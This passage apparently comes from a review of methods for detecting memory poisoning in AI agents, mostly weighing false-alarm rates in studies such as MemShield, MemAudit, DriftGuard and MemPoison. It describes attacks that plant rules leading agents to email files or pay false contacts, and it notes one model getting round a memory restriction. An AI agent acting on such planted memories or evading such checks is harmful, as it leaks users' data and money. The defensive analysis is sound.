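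The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might draw. For a particular set of 99 entries, the true false-positive rate lies between about 2% and 9% in nine cases out of ten. Deshmukh and colleagues used a slightly looser version of the bound, α + 1/(n + 1), which gives 8.2% with 30 clean examples. They acknowledge that this bound holds only on average, and that the false-positive rate exceeded 10% in 23 of their 48 combinations.

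*MemShield*'s workshop abstract (Deshmukh and Das) describes the results as within the 8.2% bound, but the presentation gives an average of 9.6%. The bound covers only the judge. The first stage has its own threshold, set to flag about 5% of clean batches, so the two stages together could flag up to about 13% without contradicting the theorem.

The method also doesn't guarantee any detection. Mistral 7B gave such high estimates to clean batches that the calibrated threshold rose to 1.0, the highest possible value. No estimate could exceed it, so the judge stayed within its false-alarm limit but never raised an alarm. This failure is at least visible before deployment, whereas Sunil and colleagues discovered only in testing that their trust scores let poisoned records through.

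### When a legitimate user changes

Agent memory can violate the assumption of exchangeability because people change jobs, projects and tastes. Suppose a developer calibrates a detector on a user's notes from a law firm, and the user then moves to a hospital. The first week adds entries about new colleagues, software and routines. These entries are legitimate, but they are not drawn from the same population as the old ones, so the 5% limit no longer applies to them.

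Nobody seems to have measured false alarms in one person's memory over months or years. The nearest evidence comes from Gowda, who calibrated MEMSAD with different sets of questions and then tested it on legitimate entries. When the questions matched the subjects the agent dealt with, MEMSAD flagged 9.0 to 13.8% of the entries, compared with zero in the main comparison. It flagged 37.0% when only half the questions matched, and 97.4% when the questions came from unrelated subjects. If the threshold were as badly calibrated as in the half-matching test, it would flag about seven of the user's first 20 notes at the hospital.

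The ranking of entries held up much better. For MINJA, the area under the ROC curve was 0.914 in every case, so only the threshold was wrong, and recalibrating should fix it. Gowda suggests a rolling window that drops old questions, and calculates that its best length is proportional to (σ/Δ)^(2/3), where σ is the spread of the scores and Δ is how much they shift at each step. If habits change eight times faster, the window should be a quarter as long. A shorter window adapts sooner but makes the threshold less accurate, because it contains fewer examples. The calculation also assumes slow change, but habits can change suddenly, such as when someone starts a new job.

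Recalibration needs fresh entries known to be legitimate. If the system uses only entries that the detector accepted, the sample excludes the rejected hospital notes, and the detector keeps rejecting similar ones. If the system uses every new entry, an attacker can plant text that gradually raises the threshold. Asking the user to confirm a few of the flagged notes would avoid both problems, but it would interrupt them during an already busy week.

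### The six example writes

Gowda and Deshmukh and colleagues did not test anything like the six example writes, so these verdicts are inferences from how the detectors work. The verdicts also assume that the agent stores (a) to (d) as separate memories and (e) and (f) in an instruction file.

| Case | MEMSAD | MemShield |
|---|---|---|
| (a) user asks for answers in French | possibly flagged, false alarm | probably no alarm |
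| (b) web page asks for trust | probably missed | missed by the first stage, possibly caught by the judge |
| (c) "this repository uses pnpm" | no alarm, unless the user often asks about this | no alarm, unless retrieved with other notes from the same session |
| (d) false payments contact | missed, unless worded like a common question | probably missed |
| (e) "run tests before committing" | possibly flagged if screened, false alarm | not seen |
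| (f) add-on's standing rule | probably missed | not seen |

The possible false alarms on (a) and (e) depend on whether MEMSAD adds the user's latest message to its list of questions before it scores the new memory. If it does, the memory will closely resemble that message. A similarity of 0.9 to the message and 0.1 on average gives a score of 0.50, just above Gowda's threshold. A developer can avoid this by leaving the current message out of the list.

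MEMSAD could flag the payments contact in (d) without information about the real contact, which the phrase rules and classifiers could not do. It would work only if the attacker worded the entry much like a question the company often asks, such as whom to write to about an invoice. Karunanidhi's false memories reused the wording of the questions they targeted, so a score of this kind might have caught some of them. But the true answers to those questions could also score high, and so could the supplier's real contact if somebody had written it down as a clear answer to the invoice question.

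## Detecting poisoning from later behaviour: a detector its author withdrew

A planted entry that looks normal in the store still has to change something the agent does. A defender can therefore watch the agent's actions instead of the text of its memories. Most agents already log their tool calls, and a monitor that reads only this log doesn't need access to the user's messages or the contents of memory.

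In 2026 Jun Wen Leong proposed a monitor of this kind to detect attacks that use memory to leak documents by email. In a later version of the work, Leong tested it on ordinary emails, found that it flagged a large share of them, and withdrew the recommendation to use it.

### Retrieving a memory, then sending an email

Leong's *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) describes the attack, which runs over four sessions. In the first, the agent is asked to look up compliance rules in the company's documents and save any it finds. One document contains a planted rule about where to send project files. The test program then discards the conversation, so the agent can later learn of the rule only from its memory. In the fourth session, the agent has an email to send, and if the attack works, a sensitive document goes to the attacker's address.

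A successful attack appears in the log as a memory retrieval followed by an email. One tool lists only the names of the stored facts, and another returns the content of a named fact. The attacker's address exists only inside a stored fact, so the agent must call the second tool before it can email that address. Rewording the planted rule defeats phrase-matching rules and many classifiers, but it doesn't change this sequence.

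Leong found no exception in 289 successful attacks across eight tests and 87 different scenarios. An agent behaves almost identically each time it repeats a scenario, so the number of scenarios matters more than the number of attacks. Counting by scenario, the upper bound on the share of exceptions ranged from about 10% to 35% across the tests, and no test met the 10% limit Leong had set in advance. The argument from the interface is stronger evidence than these counts.

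### Memories that arrive without a retrieval

The trace disappears when the framework puts memories into the prompt, because the agent then reads the attacker's address without calling a tool. The log shows only an email. Hermes, Claude Code and Letta all load some of their memory this way, so a monitor that looks for retrievals would miss attacks that use this memory or instruction files.

The trace can also disappear when the memory tools are in place. One model Leong tested got round a defence that restricted its access to memory, apparently by going back to the company's documents for the rule.

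Leong at first concluded, more boldly, that agents with a working retrieval tool chose not to use it when the planted rule was already in the prompt. A follow-up contradicted this. Leong kept the rule in the prompt and varied only whether the store also held it. The agent retrieved the rule in all 108 sessions where the store held it, and in none of the 108 where it didn't. The earlier tests had left the rule out of the store, so the agent had nothing to retrieve, and Leong withdrew that conclusion as well.

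### Failed attacks as harmless examples

The first evaluation of the monitor used 2,520 sessions of the email attack, from nine models under seven conditions, six of which had some defence. Leong trained three standard classifiers on 19 features of the fourth session's log, such as the number of retrievals and whether a retrieval came before an email. The attack succeeded in 1,919 sessions, and the other 601 served as the examples the monitor should not flag.

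Those 601 sessions were poisoned too. The agent had stored the planted rule, but a defence blocked the leak or the agent refused. A false-positive rate measured on them shows how often the monitor mistakes a failed attack for a successful one, which matters little to a user whose agent isn't under attack. The rate is also probably lower than it would be in ordinary use, because an agent that refuses to send an email has no email in its log, so the signature can't appear.

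Other aspects of the data made the monitor look better than it was. Successful attacks made up 76.2% of the sessions, so a monitor that flagged everything would have had a precision of 76.2%. The logs had only 22 different combinations of feature values among them. Leong trained the classifiers on four fifths of the sessions at a time and tested them on the rest, but with so few combinations, nearly every test log must have had an exact double in the training data. Leong accepts that the scores partly reflect this repetition.

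### The test on ordinary emails

If a user asks the agent to email the minutes to a client whose address is in its memory, the agent looks up the address and sends the email, which is the same sequence as in the attack. The 2,520 sessions included no unpoisoned session of this kind.

The corrected test covered 13 models and 4,160 sessions. The false-positive rate was between 24.7% and 57.6%, and the monitor flagged 100% of the harmless sessions in which the agent retrieved a memory before sending an email. The rule is so simple that its false-positive rate equals the share of harmless sessions in which this happens. In another of Leong's tests, one model retrieved a memory before sending an email in 88.3% of harmless sessions, though that test covered only two distinct task set-ups.

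Leong puts the precision at no more than 3.85% if 1% of sessions are attacks. The formula from the first section gives nearly the same result for the lowest false-positive rate and a detection rate of 100%:

precision = (0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.247) = 3.93%

A detection rate of about 98% would match Leong's figure, which means about 25 false alarms for every real alarm. At the highest false-positive rate, precision would be about 1.7%.

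A tester could get almost any false-positive rate for this monitor by choosing the comparison sessions. The rate would be 0% on sessions without an email and 100% on sessions in which the user asks for an email to a remembered address. A useful comparison would use a sample of the agent's normal sessions, with enough cases in which it takes the suspicious-looking action for a good reason. SENTINEL's evaluation had a similar problem because most of its harmless entries came from agents with no earlier runs to mention.

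At a base rate of 1%, half of the monitor's alarms would be real only if no more than about 1% of harmless sessions contained a retrieval before an email. An agent that needs a memory would probably use it more often than that.

### Preconditions and evidence

Leong originally advised using the signature as a lightweight pre-filter, followed by a check on the recipient. On its own, the recipient check flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside addresses, because it doesn't distinguish customers from attackers. A rule that required both a retrieval before the email and an outside recipient would still flag every email to a customer whose address the agent had looked up in its memory. A company could add its customers to an approved list, but detection would then depend on that list, and checking for a retrieval would add little.

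This attack succeeds only if the agent retrieves the planted rule, so the signature appears in every successful case. To be evidence of an attack, the signature would also have to be rare in harmless sessions. The detection rate divided by the false-positive rate is the factor by which an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack. With a detection rate of 100%, this ratio is between 1.7 (100/57.6) and 4.0 (100/24.7). At a base rate of 1%, the odds of an attack before an alarm are 1 to 99. An alarm raises them to about 4 to 99 at best, and even odds would require a ratio of 99.

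A step that an attack requires can easily be mistaken for a good detector, because it occurs in every successful attack and its false alarm rate is unknown until someone tests it on ordinary use. Its absence is more informative. If the agent can read memory only through the retrieval tool, and the log contains no retrieval before an email, then this attack didn't cause that email. After a leak, an investigator could use this to rule out some sessions.

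### Replaying a failure without one of the memories

A log of tool calls can't show whether a memory made any difference to what the agent did next. Running the same task again without that memory can. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, do this after somebody has noticed that the agent did something harmful:

1. They collect the harmful events, each with the request that triggered it and the memories the agent retrieved.
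2. They remove one of those memories, repeat the request and check whether the harm is gone. If it is, the memory gets a high influence score. They do this for each retrieved memory in turn.
3. They look for contradictions between entries on similar subjects across the whole store, using a small language model. An entry that contradicts its neighbours gets a high anomaly score.
4. They put both scores on a common scale, combine them and delete the highest-ranked entries.

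combined score = 0.6 × influence + 0.4 × anomaly

They tested this against MINJA, the attack carried out through ordinary questions, on one agent that answers multiple-choice questions and another that shops online. The table shows how often the attack succeeded before the audit and after deletion, using each score alone and both together. Poisoned entries made up 20% of the multiple-choice agent's store and 15% of the shopping agent's.

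| Agent and model | Before | Influence only | Anomaly only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| Exam questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 34.0% | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| Exam questions, DeepSeek | 70.0% | 28.0% | 49.0% | 10.0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 0.0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80.0% | 46.1% | 45.0% | 0.0% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80.0% | 45.6% | 50.0% | 0.0% |

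Deleting the same number of entries at random left the attack success rate about the same. But the zero success rates depend heavily on giving influence a weight of 0.6. With a weight of 0.4 or 0.8, between 19% and 40% of attacks still succeeded. Tan and colleagues compared the weights on the same tasks and models as in their main results, so 0.6 may not be right for a different agent.

Removing one memory at a time can also miss planted entries that have the same effect. If two entries would each be enough to redirect a purchase, removing either one leaves the other to cause the harm, so both get an influence score of zero. The method works poorly when poisoned entries are common. After the audit, 40% to 70% of attacks succeeded against the exam agent with 25% of its store poisoned. The shopping agent, with 24% of its store poisoned, did no better than before the audit, and 80% to 87% of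 attacks succeeded. Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier state of the whole memory in such cases.

An audit of one harmful event takes one replay for each retrieved memory. The exam agent retrieves five memories, so its audit takes five replays. One replay of a shopping task can run to 15 steps. This is practical after an incident. The method needs no specially trained model, and most of the expense comes from calls to the agent's own language model.

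False alarms here are harmless memories that the audit deletes, and Tan and colleagues don't count them. They argue that the exam agent must have kept its useful memories, because its attack success rate is also its error rate on the attacked questions. But that error rate doesn't cover questions the attacker didn't target. Like Forcepoint's contradiction signal, the anomaly score could easily penalise a correction.

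The tests also made the harm easy to recognise. A program counted the exam agent's answer as harmful if it was one of the four labels that the attack produces, and the shopping agent's purchase as harmful if it was the attacker's chosen product. No one had to label the poisoned memories, but these checks required knowing the attacker's goal. A real user may only notice an answer that seems wrong, and if the answer was in fact right, the replays will point to the memory that made it right.

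### Predicting the effect of a memory before the agent acts

Replays are too slow to run while a user is waiting, so DriftGuard, the system by Pan and colleagues, runs them in advance and trains a model to predict their results.

To build the training data, a language model rewrites one retrieved memory to remove anything that looks harmful and keep the rest. The agent then finishes the task from the same saved state twice, once with the original memory and once with the rewritten one. Pan and colleagues compare the two runs on four yes-or-no questions:

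- Did the agent's next action change?
- Did an attack that had succeeded now fail?
- Did a violation of the rules disappear?
- Did a task that had failed now succeed?

They repeat each comparison three times and take the majority answer. The agent retrieves four memories at a time, so this comes to about 15 runs for every action in the training data.

A seven-billion-parameter language model then learns to predict the four answers from the request, the agent's steps so far and the retrieved memories, all of which are available before the action. In use, the memory's risk is the highest of the four predicted probabilities. If that risk reaches a threshold, a larger model rewrites the memory before the agent sees it.

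The next table gives detection rates with the threshold set for a false-positive rate of 10%. Each range covers three models acting as the agent. The table also includes the best general-purpose model for comparison, Claude Opus 5 with a few worked examples in its prompt.

| Benchmark | Memories that caused one of the four changes | Detection, DriftGuard | Detection, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
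| MINJA | 5.2–6.4% | 61.0–66.8% | 45.1–53.2% |
| AgentPoison | 8.4–10.6% | 65.3–72.6% | 47.6–56.2% |
| MPBench | 2.7–4.1% | 47.7–55.2% | 33.0–39.8% |

This comparison is fairer than Leong's original one, because the model has to distinguish the responsible memory from others the agent retrieved for the same kind of task. The false alarms would still be hard to tolerate. If 1% of retrieved memories were harmful, only about 5% to 7% of flagged memories would be harmful. With four memories per action and independent errors, about a third of clean actions would have at least one memory flagged by mistake.

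DriftGuard performed worse when Pan and colleagues removed the agent's earlier steps from its input. On MINJA, its average precision across all thresholds fell from 0.50 to 0.36. A memory's effect therefore depends partly on the situation in which the agent uses it, and a judge that screens entries when they are written doesn't have that information.

As a defence, DriftGuard did much better than its detection rates suggest. Across three attacks on three benchmarks, Pan and colleagues measured attack success of 19.7% to 77.4% without a defence and 3.3% to 6.2% with DriftGuard. In the worst case, where planted memories stay inactive until a sensitive subject comes up, DriftGuard raised the agent's task success from 11.5% to 56.1%. For each benchmark, they used separate validation data to choose the risk threshold that best balanced detection rate and precision. These thresholds ranged from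 3% to 9%, and DriftGuard rewrote any memory whose predicted risk was at or above the threshold. They report attack and task success at these settings, but not a false-positive rate.

A false alarm does less damage here than with a filter that blocks entries, since the rewriting is supposed to preserve harmless content. But when Pan and colleagues lowered the threshold until DriftGuard rewrote nearly every memory, task success collapsed on all three benchmarks. The comparison of defences covers only agents under attack, so it doesn't measure how much worse an agent would perform at the chosen thresholds when nobody is attacking it.

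DriftGuard added 1.52 seconds and 986 tokens per task, compared with 6.19 seconds and 2,603 tokens for A-MemGuard. About 80% of DriftGuard's time went on rewriting, so fewer false alarms would also make it faster. Running the replays during use would have taken roughly 20 times as long. Like MemAudit, DriftGuard was developed by changing one memory at a time, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't capture memories that do harm only in combination.

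### Influence and the six example writes

A memory can strongly influence an agent's behaviour and still be harmless. The user's request for French changes everything the agent writes, and a supplier's real address determines where its emails go. MemAudit avoids flagging such memories by starting from a harmful event. DriftGuard relies on the rewriting model to leave harmless content alone, and Pan and colleagues discard training examples in which the model changed it. But that model has no more information than any other judge about which payments contact is real.

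Nobody has tested these methods on the six example writes, so the verdicts below are inferences. They assume that the agent retrieves (a) to (d) from memory through a logged tool and that (e) and (f) are in an instruction file.

| Case | Retrieval before an email | MemAudit | DriftGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) user asks for answers in French | false alarm whenever the agent looks this up before an email | not examined unless something goes wrong | probably no alarm |
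| (b) web page asks for trust | missed, unless an email follows | found only if somebody notices the biased advice | possibly flagged |
| (c) "this repository uses pnpm" | no alarm, unless an email follows | not examined unless something goes wrong | probably no alarm |
| (d) false payments contact | flagged when the agent writes to the contact, as a real one would be | probably found once the fraud is known | uncertain |
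| (e) "run tests before committing" | not seen | not covered | not covered |
| (f) add-on's standing rule | not seen | not covered | not covered |

MemAudit has the best chance of settling (d), because by then the company has learned from outside the agent that the contact was false, though it may already have paid the money.

### Drift over many sessions

Some planted memories show no effect for a long time, or change the agent's behaviour too gradually for any one session to look wrong. In an article republished by Stuff, a computer scientist at the University of Regina describes studying this problem with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary. They examined 2,614 simulated attacks, each followed over several steps, and sorted them into four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift.

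An evaluation that judged each step separately could miss slow-drift attacks and backdoors, which wait for a trigger, until their effects appeared in later interactions. In some attacks, the agent's behaviour looked more worrying at one stage and less so at the next before the attack developed, so a monitor that cleared an agent after a few quiet sessions could stop watching too early. The researchers recommend judging the whole sequence of interactions.

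The 2,614 trajectories are all attacks, so they can't show how often an agent's behaviour changes in a similar way during ordinary use. For example, when a user changes jobs, the agent's behaviour will also change over several weeks, and that change may be just as uneven.

Watching for longer also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a monitor wrongly flags a harmless session with probability f, and sessions are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n sessions is 1 − (1 − f)^n. With a false-positive rate of 1% per session, that chance is about 39% over 50 sessions. Keeping it at 5% would require a rate of about 0.1% per session. Judging all 50 sessions together would avoid some of the repeated decisions, but a developer would then need many complete 50-session histories of harmless use to set the threshold.

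## Two side-by-side tests of defences, with and without attacks

Most detectors so far have been tested on their own agents, attacks and harmless examples, which makes them hard to rank. Two papers from 2026 each put several defences through the same test. *MemPoison*, a benchmark that Jifeng Gao and colleagues at Nanjing University published in July, measures how well twelve defences stop attacks. (An unrelated attack has the same name.) *The Price of Safety*, by Pritom Bhowmik, whose current version dates from September, measures what four defences do to conversations that contain no attack. The two papers test different defences, so readers can't combine the attack results from one with the false alarms from the other.

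### How MemPoison works

Each of MemPoison's 1,227 cases has a harmless background, one or more messages from an attacker that may enter memory, and a later task. For each task, Gao and colleagues specify the right answer and the answer the attacker wants. They run every case with and without the attacker's messages. Clean accuracy is the share of runs without the attacker's messages in which the agent gives the right answer. The attack success rate, which the paper calls the "behavioral corruption rate", is the share of runs with those messages in which the agent gives the attacker's answer.

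The cases have three levels of difficulty:

- **Single record** (353 cases): one entry openly states the falsehood or the harmful instruction.
- **Split** (253 cases): several entries look plausible separately and do harm only when the agent retrieves them together.
- **Dormant** (621 cases): an entry has no effect until a particular ordinary task comes up, such as a month-end report.

Human reviewers rejected 1,007 of 2,575 candidate cases. Most of the rejected cases were single-record attacks, which were often too blunt or too easy to detect. A defence may therefore do better against crude real-world attacks than it does in this test.

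A program scores each answer by comparing its words with the two target answers. Two people labelled 800 answers to check the program. When both labelled an answer clean or both labelled it poisoned, the program's score nearly always matched theirs. But it counted as poisoned 63 answers that both people had labelled ambiguous, so the attack success rates may be somewhat too high.

Gao and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with three kinds of memory store. The agent retrieved three entries for each task. Without a defence, clean accuracy ranged from 91% to 97% and attack success from 55% to 67%. GPT-5 had the highest rate on both measures, perhaps because a model that uses its memory well also uses planted entries well. Attacks succeeded more often when the store kept whole messages (67.9%) than when it split them into separate facts (56.6%).

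### Twelve defences against the same attacks

The table gives averages over the ten models. Half of the cases are dormant attacks, so they influence the column for all attacks the most.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success, all | Single record | Split | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Source weighting at retrieval | 94.0% | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
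| Consistency check | 93.7% | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Novelty filter | 94.0% | 43.4% | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
| These three combined | 93.8% | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 93.3% | 27.7% | 12.6% | 30.4% | 35.1% |
| Language-model judge | 93.8% | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Erase-and-check | 93.1% | 27.7% | 10.8% | 30.5% | 36.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 93.2% | 28.1% | 9.2% | 31.4% | 37.6% |
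| Perplexity filter | 61.3% | 58.6% | 50.5% | 45.2% | 68.8% |
| Perplexity with novelty | 93.2% | 30.5% | 20.7% | 28.1% | 37.0% |
| Input moderation | 93.6% | 30.8% | 14.7% | 31.6% | 39.6% |
| Memory sanitisation | 93.0% | 27.3% | 8.4% | 29.8% | 37.0% |

Memory sanitisation strips command-like phrases from an entry and stores the rest if the remaining risk is low. Erase-and-check removes suspicious passages and then examines what is left, while SmoothLLM judges several slightly altered copies of the entry. All three stop most single-record attacks, but more than a third of dormant attacks still succeed. A dormant entry can read like an ordinary office rule, so there is little to strip out.

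The language-model judge (Qwen3-8B) is the best single defence overall, and its results vary less with the type of attack. The consistency check does better on single records, which usually contradict something in the background.

The perplexity filter, which rejects improbable wording, cuts clean accuracy by a third and hardly reduces attacks, because genuine work notes are full of improbable strings such as web addresses and settings, while planted entries are often fluent. Single-record attacks succeed slightly more often with the filter, probably because it discards true entries that would have competed with the false one. In the tests for *InjecMEM* (2026), a perplexity filter did remove the planted text but also blocked a substantial share of harmless pages.

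Source weighting multiplies an entry's relevance by a trust weight, from 1.0 for the original background down to 0.3 for messages from other agents. It does little against attacks contained in a single record but cuts the success of split attacks by two thirds. A split attack works only if several of its pieces are among the three retrieved entries, so lowering the rank of one piece can stop it. This protection would probably be weaker in an agent that retrieves more entries, since undefended split attacks succeeded much more often when Gao and colleagues raised that number.

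These figures are not detection rates, because more than half of the single-record attacks fail without any defence. Gao and colleagues traced the planted entries and found that write-time defences blocked an average of 40.2% of single-record attacks. Another 25.8% got into memory and influenced the answer. The remaining third got in but had no effect, because the agent either didn't retrieve them or retrieved them without changing its answer.

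A better search method can also help. On Mem0 with 500 stored records, attacks succeeded in about 40% of cases when retrieval combined keywords with embeddings, and in about 21% when it used embeddings alone, which also raised clean accuracy. Using embeddings alone helped more than the novelty filter did in the main test, and it doesn't refuse any memory writes. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different stores.

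### Clean accuracy without legitimate updates

Apart from the plain perplexity filter, no defence lowers clean accuracy by more than 1.5 points. For several of these defences, though, the test can't show whether such a small loss means very few false alarms.

The consistency check and the novelty filter store the background entries without screening them, and the runs without an attack contain no other entries. These filters therefore could not raise a false alarm in those runs, and the small drops in their clean accuracy must be noise. Source weighting has the same advantage, because the background entries get the highest trust weight. The source labels separate harmless entries from planted ones perfectly, so the test can't measure the loss of genuine evidence that Karunanidhi found.

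Where defences had adjustable thresholds, Gao and colleagues set them with the aim of keeping 85% of clean memories in a separate calibration set, a false-positive rate of about 15%. At that rate, if 1% of writes were attacks, only about 6% of alarms would be real, even if the defence caught every attack. Yet these defences hardly reduced the agents' accuracy when there were no attacks, so either the agents didn't need most of the refused memories or the filters refused fewer clean memories in the main test than in calibration.

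Gao and colleagues also describe a more suitable test. They take a fact the task requires out of the background and supply it later as a legitimate update, so the agent can answer only if the defence lets the update in. A control defence that rejects every update blocked all the attacks, but accuracy fell to 2.2%. If this defence had exempted the background, as the other two filters do, it would presumably have kept clean accuracy near 94% in the main test.

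In the control, the scoring program counted 3.7% of answers as the attacker's even though every attack was blocked. The 3.9% attack success rate against the combined defence on single records may therefore be close to the lowest rate the benchmark can measure.

### Two formulas and the six example writes

Both of MemPoison's own write filters are simple enough to work out by hand:

consistency risk = 0.45 × overlap + 0.35 × mismatch + 0.20 × update wording

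novelty risk = 0.55 × new words + 0.25 × new identifiers + 0.20 × external markers

Overlap is the share of words a write has in common with a trusted entry. A mismatch is a different email address, domain or similar identifier. Update wording includes "replace" and "switch". The consistency check rejects a write if its risk is above 0.58. The novelty filter compares a write with everything in trusted memory and rejects it if its score is above 0.68.

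Suppose a supplier emails a new billing address, and 70% of the words match the entry on file. The consistency risk is 0.45 × 0.7 + 0.35 = 0.665, so the check rejects the write, whether it is genuine or forged. The runs without attacks include no such change, although it is the kind of legitimate update the check is most likely to block.

The novelty filter depends almost entirely on identifiers. A write made up of new words, but with no new identifier or external marker, scores only 0.55 and passes. This also explains the filter's poor result on single records, because an attack that overwrites a familiar fact can reuse most of that fact's words.

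The table applies both formulas to the example writes, assuming that file edits also go through the filters and that the entry in (b) includes the site's address.

| Case | Consistency check | Novelty filter |
|---|---|---|
| (a) user asks for answers in French | no alarm | no alarm |
| (b) web page asks for trust | missed | flagged if most of the words are new |
| (c) "this repository uses pnpm" | no alarm | no alarm |
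| (d) false payments contact | missed if none is on file, otherwise probably flagged | flagged if the address and most words are new, as a real one would be |
| (e) "run tests before committing" | no alarm | no alarm |
| (f) add-on's standing rule | missed, unless it changes a known address | missed, unless it contains a new address |

The filters do well on the three legitimate cases because none of them contains an address. A user who asked the agent to remember a new dentist's email address could easily trigger the novelty filter.

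### Ninety runs without an attack

Bhowmik instead gave the defences only harmless text. The test uses five conversations from LoCoMo, a collection of long chats with questions about their contents. Bhowmik cut each conversation to 150 turns and removed the questions whose evidence was in the missing part, which left 255 questions. The agent reads a conversation turn by turn, stores memories, and then answers the questions from those memories.

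The six set-ups were no defence, each of four defences alone, and all four together. Each went through every conversation three times, for a total of 90 runs. Only the defence changed between set-ups; the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, extracted the memories, answered the questions and made the judgements for the model-based defences.

The conversations contain no attacks, so every memory a defence withholds is a false alarm. Bhowmik calls the share of screened items that a defence withholds its false-quarantine rate.

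| Defence | Stage | Items screened, three runs | Items withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight regular expressions (text patterns) | write | 2,250 | 0 |
| Model-based screen | write | 2,250 | 9 (0.4%) |
| Model-based filter | read | 7,650 | 169 (2.2%) |

The fourth defence, a provenance check, looks for text from untrusted sources. These conversations had none, so the check could not raise an alarm.

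The write-time screen blocked the same three turns in each run, nine items in total, so asking it again would not have corrected these mistakes. The read-time filter judged ten memories for each question and withheld at least one in 14.9% of cases. An audit of 50 of these decisions found 48 unjustified. With a sample that small, the true share of unjustified decisions could be from about 86% to over 99%.

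If 1% of screened items were attacks and each defence caught them all, about 72% of the write-time screen's alarms would be real, compared with 31% for the read-time filter. These are upper limits, because Bhowmik didn't test whether either defence catches attacks.

### Why the read-time filter makes more mistakes

A write-time screen checks each entry once, while a read-time filter checks it every time a question retrieves it, so the filter can repeatedly drop an entry it tends to misjudge. In this test, the read-time filter made 3.4 times as many checks as the write-time screen, and its error rate per check was more than five times as high. Together, these differences explain why the filter raised 169 false alarms and the screen raised 9.

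Bhowmik suggests that the higher error rate comes from missing context. When the agent stores a memory, the turn it came from is still available. At retrieval, the filter has only a short sentence to compare with the question and the other retrieved memories. The filter also applies a different test, since it can reject a memory that matches the question poorly. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

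A false alarm at read time is easier to undo than one at write time. The withheld memory stays in the store and may reach the agent next time, while a turn blocked at write time never produces a memory unless the system keeps a copy. An agent that stores many facts but rarely uses them would also make fewer judgements at read time than at write time, which would offset part of the difference.

### What accuracy conceals

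A withheld memory lowers accuracy only if a question needs it and no other retrieved memory contains the same information. The read-time filter affected about 114 of the 765 answers across the three runs. If one in ten of those had changed from right to wrong, accuracy would have fallen by 1.5 percentage points, much less than the experiment could reliably detect.

The screening pipeline that Karunanidhi tested refused to store 109 ordinary exchanges. None of them contained the answer to a benchmark question, so the refusals did not affect the score, but a user who later asked about one of those exchanges would have found it missing.

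Withholding memories can improve an agent's answers. When Karunanidhi's agent retrieved 50 memories instead of 15, its accuracy on questions that draw on several sessions fell from 74% to 61%, because the agent counted plausible but irrelevant material. A filter that discards memories more or less at random could remove enough of this material to make up for the useful facts it loses.

### The cost that came from a different model

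The first version of *The Price of Safety* reported a clearer loss of accuracy. The table shows how much each defence changed accuracy compared with no defence, and its token overhead, which is the tokens processed for the defence as a percentage of those the agent itself used.

| Defence | Change in accuracy, points | 95% interval | Token overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | +1.8 | −1.7 to +5.6 | 0.0% |
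| Provenance check | +1.9 | −2.2 to +6.0 | 0.0% |
| Model-based screen, write time | +3.1 | −0.9 to +7.1 | 1.2% |
| Model-based filter, read time | −4.4 | −9.0 to −0.05 | 2.7% |
| All four | −3.1 | −7.4 to +1.0 | 4.1% |

Only the read-time filter's interval excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. Bhowmik later discovered that GPT-4o-mini had both made the filter's judgements and answered the questions in the filter's runs, while Gemini had answered them in the runs without a defence. The comparison therefore measured the change of model along with the filter. No call had failed, and all the numbers had looked plausible.

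The change of model accounted for roughly three points of the reported loss, or about two thirds. The filter accounted for the remaining 1.5 points or so, which is less than the apparent gains from the regular expressions and the provenance check. Those two defences withheld nothing, so their gains must be noise. In the current version, accuracy on a single conversation still shifts by up to nine points with these two defences.

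Some of that noise comes from the memory store. Mem0, the memory system in these tests, includes the date in its instructions to the model. Two stores built from the same conversation on different days matched on at most 47 of 150 turns, so Bhowmik fixed the date for the rebuilt stores. More runs would reduce random variation, but there would still be only five conversations. A test that treats each conversation as one observation has only 32 possible combinations of gains and losses, so its p-value can't fall below 0.0625, however large the effect.

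The first version's false-quarantine rate of 33.6% for the read-time filter also needs correcting. The counts for individual runs add up to 756 withheld memories, which is 33.6% of 2,250, the number of turns the agent read. Dividing 756 by the roughly 7,650 judgements the filter made gives 9.9%. The change of model probably explains much of the further fall to 2.2%, though Bhowmik also rebuilt the stores.

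The earlier code had another fault that could have made the defences look better. When a model call still failed after several attempts, the code treated the memory as harmless, so during an outage the detector would raise no false alarms and catch no attacks. The current code stops the run instead.

The small token overheads are more reassuring, although the figures for the model-based defences come from GPT-4o-mini. The agent already calls a model to extract memories from every turn, so one more short judgement adds little to the total. The percentage overhead would be higher for an agent that used fewer tokens to extract memories.

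### Requests that friendly conversations lack

The regular expressions never fired, but this result covers only 750 different turns, because each run repeated the same text. If the turns were independent, the false-positive rate could still be about 0.4%. More importantly, conversations between friends catching up may contain few of the instruction-like updates that detectors confuse with attacks, such as "from now on, answer in French", and no tool results. The lack of tool results matters because, in Liu's comparison of classifiers, false alarms on ordinary prose did not predict those on tool results.

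*Hidden in Memory* covers part of the gap with 70 direct requests of the form "Please remember this about me". The researchers tested several models on these requests, with two sets of protective instructions in the system prompt. Every model tried to save at least 98.6% of the requests. Over all 840 attempts, the saved memory matched the request in 95.1% of cases. In 40 of the 41 failures, the assistant saved a memory that differed from the request, so counting only blocked writes would have missed these errors.

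These 70 requests contained no outside material, so the assistant never had to separate the user's wishes from somebody else's text. Neither they nor the LoCoMo chats test what happens when a user asks an agent to save a supplier's address from an email, where the request is trustworthy but the address may not be.

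## What false alarms cost, and what to do with a flagged memory

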